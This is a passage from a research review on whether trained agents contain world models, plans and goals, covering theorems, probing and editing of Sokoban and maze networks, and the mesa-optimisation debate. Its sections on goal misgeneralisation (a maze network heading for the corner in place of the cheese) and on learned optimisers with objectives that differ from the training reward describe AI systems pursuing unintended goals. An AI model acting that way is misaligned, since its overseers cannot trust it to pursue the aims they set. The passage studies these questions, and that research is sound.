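The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always observes the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the estimate is less precise and $\delta$ must be below 0.5. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ could toss a coin between the two alternatives whatever $k$ was, so its choices would contain no information.

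The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. For the goals in the proof, the agent can do no better than to make its opening choice and then move at random, which will eventually produce the required number of attempts because there is no time limit. Only the opening choice uses its knowledge of the environment. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the transitions, and the theorem would fail.

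Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The experimenter can offer the agent a choice between a run of misses and a run of arrivals in $a$. With $p=0.75$, the probability of four arrivals in a row is 0.32, of one miss 0.25, and of five arrivals 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers four arrivals to one miss, and one miss to five arrivals. From those two choices alone, the experimenter can infer that $p$ is between 0.72 and 0.76.

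*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume an agent is competent at every goal in a large set, because real agents do well on some tasks and fail on others, and a gap can go unnoticed until a long plan depends on it. A single badly learned transition can also ruin a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent rarely needs that transition.

Richens and colleagues tested agents with this kind of unevenness in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method degrades gradually in small environments. But an accurate average can hide a large error in one transition, which is what the objection is about.

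### Why the two-step network falls outside the theorems

Wang and colleagues' networks adapted quickly, but neither theorem applies to them. The 2024 theorem excludes tasks like the two-step task, where the action affects the reward through the place it leads to. It also requires good decisions under changes to all the relevant variables, but the networks only had to adapt when a different place began to give more reward.

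The task itself, at least in its 2018 version, comes closer to meeting the conditions of the later theorem. If we treat which place is better as a hidden part of the state, the system can get from any state to any other, because the places swap from time to time with a fixed probability. Cifuentes's extension allows part of the state to be hidden. In the 2016 version, the better place never changes within an episode, so the system can't get from every state to every other.

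The main obstacle is that the networks receive no goals, so an experimenter can't offer them a choice between "at most 7" and "more than 7". One could perhaps treat the belief that a is better as an instruction to go to a, and likewise for b. This gives two goals of depth one, but at that depth even perfect performance reveals nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. For example, a single number is enough to play the task well, and choosing A whenever that number favours a is the right policy for any common-transition probability above one half.

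A network trained differently could meet the conditions. Suppose the transitions varied between episodes and each trial came with an instruction, such as to reach a three times in a row before visiting b. After giving the network time to learn the current transitions, an experimenter could copy its hidden state many times, give each copy a different pair of alternatives, and find the switching point. If the transitions then reversed, the switching point should move from about 75 in 100 to about 25 in 100 as the network experienced the new ones. With the weights frozen, this shift would show that inner learning had updated the policy's information about where A leads, which planner-like stay probabilities do not show.

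### A recoverable model, a consulted model and a goal

Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns this implicit kind of model, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices.

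This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite in its place. The older theorem supposedly shows that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues point out, it only shows that under strong assumptions the controller has a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. The new theorem yields transition probabilities that one could use to simulate the environment.

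But an observer may be able to recover a model that the agent never consults. Three different agents could answer the ten-attempt question correctly:

- One simulates ten attempts at A many times over and counts the arrivals in a.
- Another stores the number 0.75 and opens with B whenever $k/10$ is smaller.
- A third has a list with the entry B for every $k$ up to 7 and the entry A from 8 onwards.

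The simulating agent uses a full outcome model. The agent with the stored number also uses a transition probability when it chooses, but it doesn't predict any particular sequence of events. The agent with the list uses no prediction, and outer learning could have filled in the entries by rewarding whichever opening worked more often. All three make the same choices, so the procedure recovers the same estimate of 0.8 from each.

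Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that requiring a world model for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

A stored list of answers becomes implausible when the range of goals is large. According to Cifuentes, the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network of realistic size could store a separate answer for each. If a network also succeeds at goals it has never practised, it is probably working out its answers from some shared information about the environment. This is a good argument that the network uses its model of the environment, and probably the best that behaviour alone can provide. But the argument relies on the network's limited size and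 on the novelty of the goals. The theorem requires neither, and it also holds for an agent with an impossibly long list.

Conversely, an agent might consult an accurate model but plan badly with it, and so fail at too many goals to satisfy the competence condition. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could then miss what the agent has learned, while a method that examines the agent's internal activity might find it.

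The theorem takes goals as given, so it provides no evidence about them. Richens and colleagues contrast their procedure, which infers a model from a policy and a goal, with planning, which produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. In their procedure, the experimenter gives the agent its goal as an input, so the agent has something like a goal representation by design.

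Wang and colleagues' networks have no such input, and their choices fit more than one combination of goal and model. A network that keeps choosing A might be trying to reach a, with a model in which A leads to a, or trying to reach b, with a model in which A leads to b. Training rewarded it for reaching the better place, but assuming that this is its goal would assume the answer to the question.

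## Finding plans and goals inside a network

When a network's choices don't show which goal it has, if any, its internal activity may contain further evidence. Researchers can try to read a plan or goal from that activity, then alter the activity and see whether behaviour changes to match.

### Reading a variable, then changing it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some variable from a network's activity. To build one, a researcher takes four steps:

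1. Run the trained network through many episodes and record its activity $g$ at each step.
2. Label each record with the true value of the variable, such as whether the left arm is currently better.
3. Fit a vector $w_k$ for each possible value $k$, so that the score $w_k\cdot g$ tends to be highest for the true value.
4. Test the probe on new episodes.

An accurate probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the probe may have computed part of it itself. One control is to fit the same kind of probe to the network's raw input. If that probe is equally accurate, the network need not have computed anything. Another control is to probe an untrained network, since random recurrent weights can preserve a lot of the history, as Mikulik and colleagues found.

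Even a probe that passes both controls doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose one hidden unit tracks the better arm and drives the choice, while a second unit copies the first but has no effect on the output. A probe can read the better arm from either unit, but only flipping the first makes the network switch arms.

Showing that the network uses a variable therefore requires an intervention. The researcher edits the activity so that it encodes a different value of the variable, and checks whether the network behaves as if the variable had that value. Because a large edit can disrupt any network, behaviour has to change in the predicted direction more often than it does after random edits of the same size. A failed edit is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information in other, unedited units.

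### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called DRC that learned the game by model-free training. It solved more puzzles if it had to wait a few steps before its first move. This looked like planning, although the network had no built-in model for predicting the results of its moves.

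Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent on 250 million steps of the game and looked for plans in its hidden state. The board was 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. Each of the network's three layers had the same 8 by 8 layout, with 32 numbers for each square, and the network updated its hidden state three times before every move.

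For each square, the researchers fitted probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended, because both answers depended on what the agent did later. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both answers far better than a probe given the raw board.

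Drawn on the board, the decoded directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. To measure this improvement, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. With these updates, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

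For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activity $g_{x,y}$ at particular squares by adding the probe's own vectors:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" on the short route, and the vector for the direction to follow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits to one layer at a time, over 200 puzzles of each kind.

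| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe vectors, so disruption alone can't explain the difference. Many of the edits also concerned squares that the agent hadn't reached yet. If the network only linked the current board to the next move, we wouldn't expect those edits to make the agent take another route.

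These puzzles were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on hard puzzles from a standard collection. Their probe predicted the direction of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also used a more precise edit, which changes the activity $h$ only as much as it takes to raise the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

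$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's vector. They fitted several probes and, for each one, compared how well it predicted the future with how often an edit based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The table's prediction score, F1, combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Variable | Prediction score | Edits that worked |
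|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probes could predict fairly well which box the agent would move next, but editing that information in the network made almost no difference. The editing test suggests that the agent's behavior depends mostly on the planned box moves. From the probe results alone, the researchers might have concluded that the network chose a box and then worked out how to move it.

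Even those edits failed about half the time, in many cases because they would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

Differences in method may explain why the rate for the agent's own moves was low, while Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's route nearly always worked. Bush and colleagues edited several squares and repeated the edits at every step, in puzzles with an easy alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and they suspect that information about the other squares then contradicted the edit.

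The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. The decoded plan was unusually poor at the start of these circles and improved faster during them than at comparable times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. Reward training had apparently favoured circling because the delay gave the network time to improve its plan.

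In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the planning to the network's weights. Certain channels of the hidden state each store future pushes in one direction. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes a position, so they can extend a route from one square to the next. The researchers describe these weights as part of a learned transition model.

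So a network without a built-in outcome model can still learn one, even when training is model-free. This removes one reason to doubt that Wang and colleagues' two-step networks plan, but it is weak evidence that they do, because a single number and a fixed link are enough for the two-step task. No rule that simple would work in Sokoban, where the right move depends on the whole layout and on pushes dozens of steps away, so learning to plan can increase reward much more there.

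The Sokoban network also adapts in a different sense, because it sees the whole board and has no latent state to infer. It uses its hidden state to compute rather than to collect evidence. The rules for pushing were the same in every puzzle, and the network appears to store them in its weights. It can make a new plan for a new layout, but these results give no reason to expect it to adapt with frozen weights if pushes started to work differently.

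### A target that an experimenter can move

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't show what goal the plan serves. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network often passed it and navigated skilfully to the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains skilful in a new situation but its behaviour serves a target other than the intended one. During training, the corner and the cheese had almost always been in the same place, so the rewards couldn't distinguish the two targets.

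*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined this network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network went to the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes diverged predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. They concluded that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

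The researchers then looked for activity that represented the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at that position. The researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the separation point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

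Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value could also steer the network, which often headed for the corresponding spot instead of the real cheese. This worked best for spots near the usual route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than any of these edits, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. Editing them redirects behaviour, but it is less clear that they represent a desired outcome. Much like moving the cheese in the network's input, the edit changes where the cheese seems to be but not whether it is worth having. A rule such as "move towards the strongest signal in these channels" would respond to the edit in the same way. A test closer to outcome devaluation would change what the cheese is worth to the network and leave its encoded position unchanged.

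The network's behaviour when it goes to the corner is ambiguous too. It may represent the corner as a destination, or it may just prefer moves up and to the right, which would usually take it there if it is also good at avoiding dead ends. Goal misgeneralisation shows that one can't infer a network's target from its training reward, but it doesn't show that the network represents the target it reaches.

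### Measuring goal-directedness

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The natural approach is to compare an agent's actions with the best actions for a candidate goal, but an agent can have a goal and lack the ability to reach it. Everitt and colleagues therefore published a measure in 2025 that accounts for the agent's relevant capabilities. An earlier measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, is based on how well an assumed goal predicts the agent's behaviour. A two-step network that follows the latent-state rule would presumably do well on that earlier measure, because assuming that its goal is to reach the better place predicts its choices.

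Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through mazes drawn in text, one move at a time, with the whole maze in view. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This test would probably have revealed a fixed preference for certain directions, which might explain some of the cheese network's behaviour.

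Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and then reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves in those mazes took it towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key. So an agent that handles a necessary subgoal perfectly can still be drawn to an object that only looks like a subgoal.

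The researchers could decode a coarse map from the model's activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. A decoded map can help explain mistakes, since a wrong move may make sense if the model has misplaced the goal by a square. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with its decoded map, but this correlation does not show whether the map guides the actions. Editing the goal's position in the model's activity would test that more directly.

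### The debate about learned optimisers

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are particularly interested in whether trained networks search for ways to achieve goals of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the reward used to train it. For instance, if every door in training is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things instead.

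This definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless cite Duan and colleagues' RL² among the work showing that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms.

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 LessWrong post, brought the question to a wider audience. It summarised an interview with Botvinick about the 2018 prefrontal cortex paper, which he co-wrote, and described how a second learning algorithm emerges during training. One reader took this as evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to avoid, but became less sure after another commenter replied.

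The commenter replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory, since any successful policy for a hidden task has to adapt, whether or not the network contains a search. The commenter concluded that the bandit results were almost no evidence for a search. Hubinger agreed that the results weren't new evidence for mesa-optimisation, since they didn't show anything about the networks' internal structure.

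Another commenter suggested that such a network might just pick whichever option had recently given the most reward. A reply objected that the networks' activity suggests they do something more sophisticated, approximating Bayesian inference about the task. Later work on belief states supports this objection. But as the same reply noted, a fairly simple rule can turn the result of that inference into a choice, and such a rule doesn't need to compare plans or represent an objective.

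One participant in the discussion thought Duan and colleagues' maze agent could hardly find its target so quickly without some kind of search. The agent does search the maze by moving through it, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires a search through possible plans inside the network. We can't tell from the agent's route alone whether that happened. If "search" or "optimisation" covered any process that moves towards a target, including a thermostat's, every successful adaptive policy would be an optimiser, and we couldn't infer from that label whether a network plans.

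The Sokoban networks come closer to the stricter definition, but researchers disagree about how close. Bush and colleagues think their network evaluates its plans, and compare its method to a search that runs forward and backward at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a signal for the value of a plan, or several plans held at once, so they concluded, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search in this sense. It could be improving a single plan by rules of thumb that already contain the aim of getting boxes to targets. A network can therefore have a plan that controls its behaviour without clearly having the explicit objective in Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

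### Which tests researchers have run on networks that adapt

Researchers have often applied the first test, decoding, to networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found units that reflected volatility, Hattori and colleagues decoded values, and Ji-An and colleagues found something close to a belief about which place gives reward.

Researchers have also intervened on these networks. When Hattori and colleagues silenced part of their network, its choices depended less on past rewards. This shows that the choices relied on those units, but not that the units carried a specific value that would push a choice in a specific direction. Mikulik and colleagues came closer to a targeted edit when they replaced a bandit network's activity with activity computed from an ideal player's counts. Ritter and colleagues' agent restores its own earlier memory contents, which then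 affect its choices. All of these interventions concern what the network has learned about the past or the present task. None changed the predicted outcome of an action the network hadn't yet taken, or the worth of such an outcome.

The ordinary two-step task doesn't allow that test, because a probe needs examples of each value it is meant to distinguish. In every episode, action A usually leads to place a and a reward is worth the same, so neither the transitions nor the goal varies. A suitable network would have to train on episodes that differ in both their transitions and the worth of their outcomes.

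A researcher could then fit one probe for where the actions lead and another for which place is better. Editing only the representation found by the first probe should reverse the network's choice. That would show that the network uses information about the transitions, but a network that had learned a response to each combination of transitions and better place would also reverse its choice. A stricter test would change the predicted result of A but not B, so that both actions seem to lead to b. A network that uses a separate prediction for each action should then have no strong preference between them, even if no such case occurred in training.
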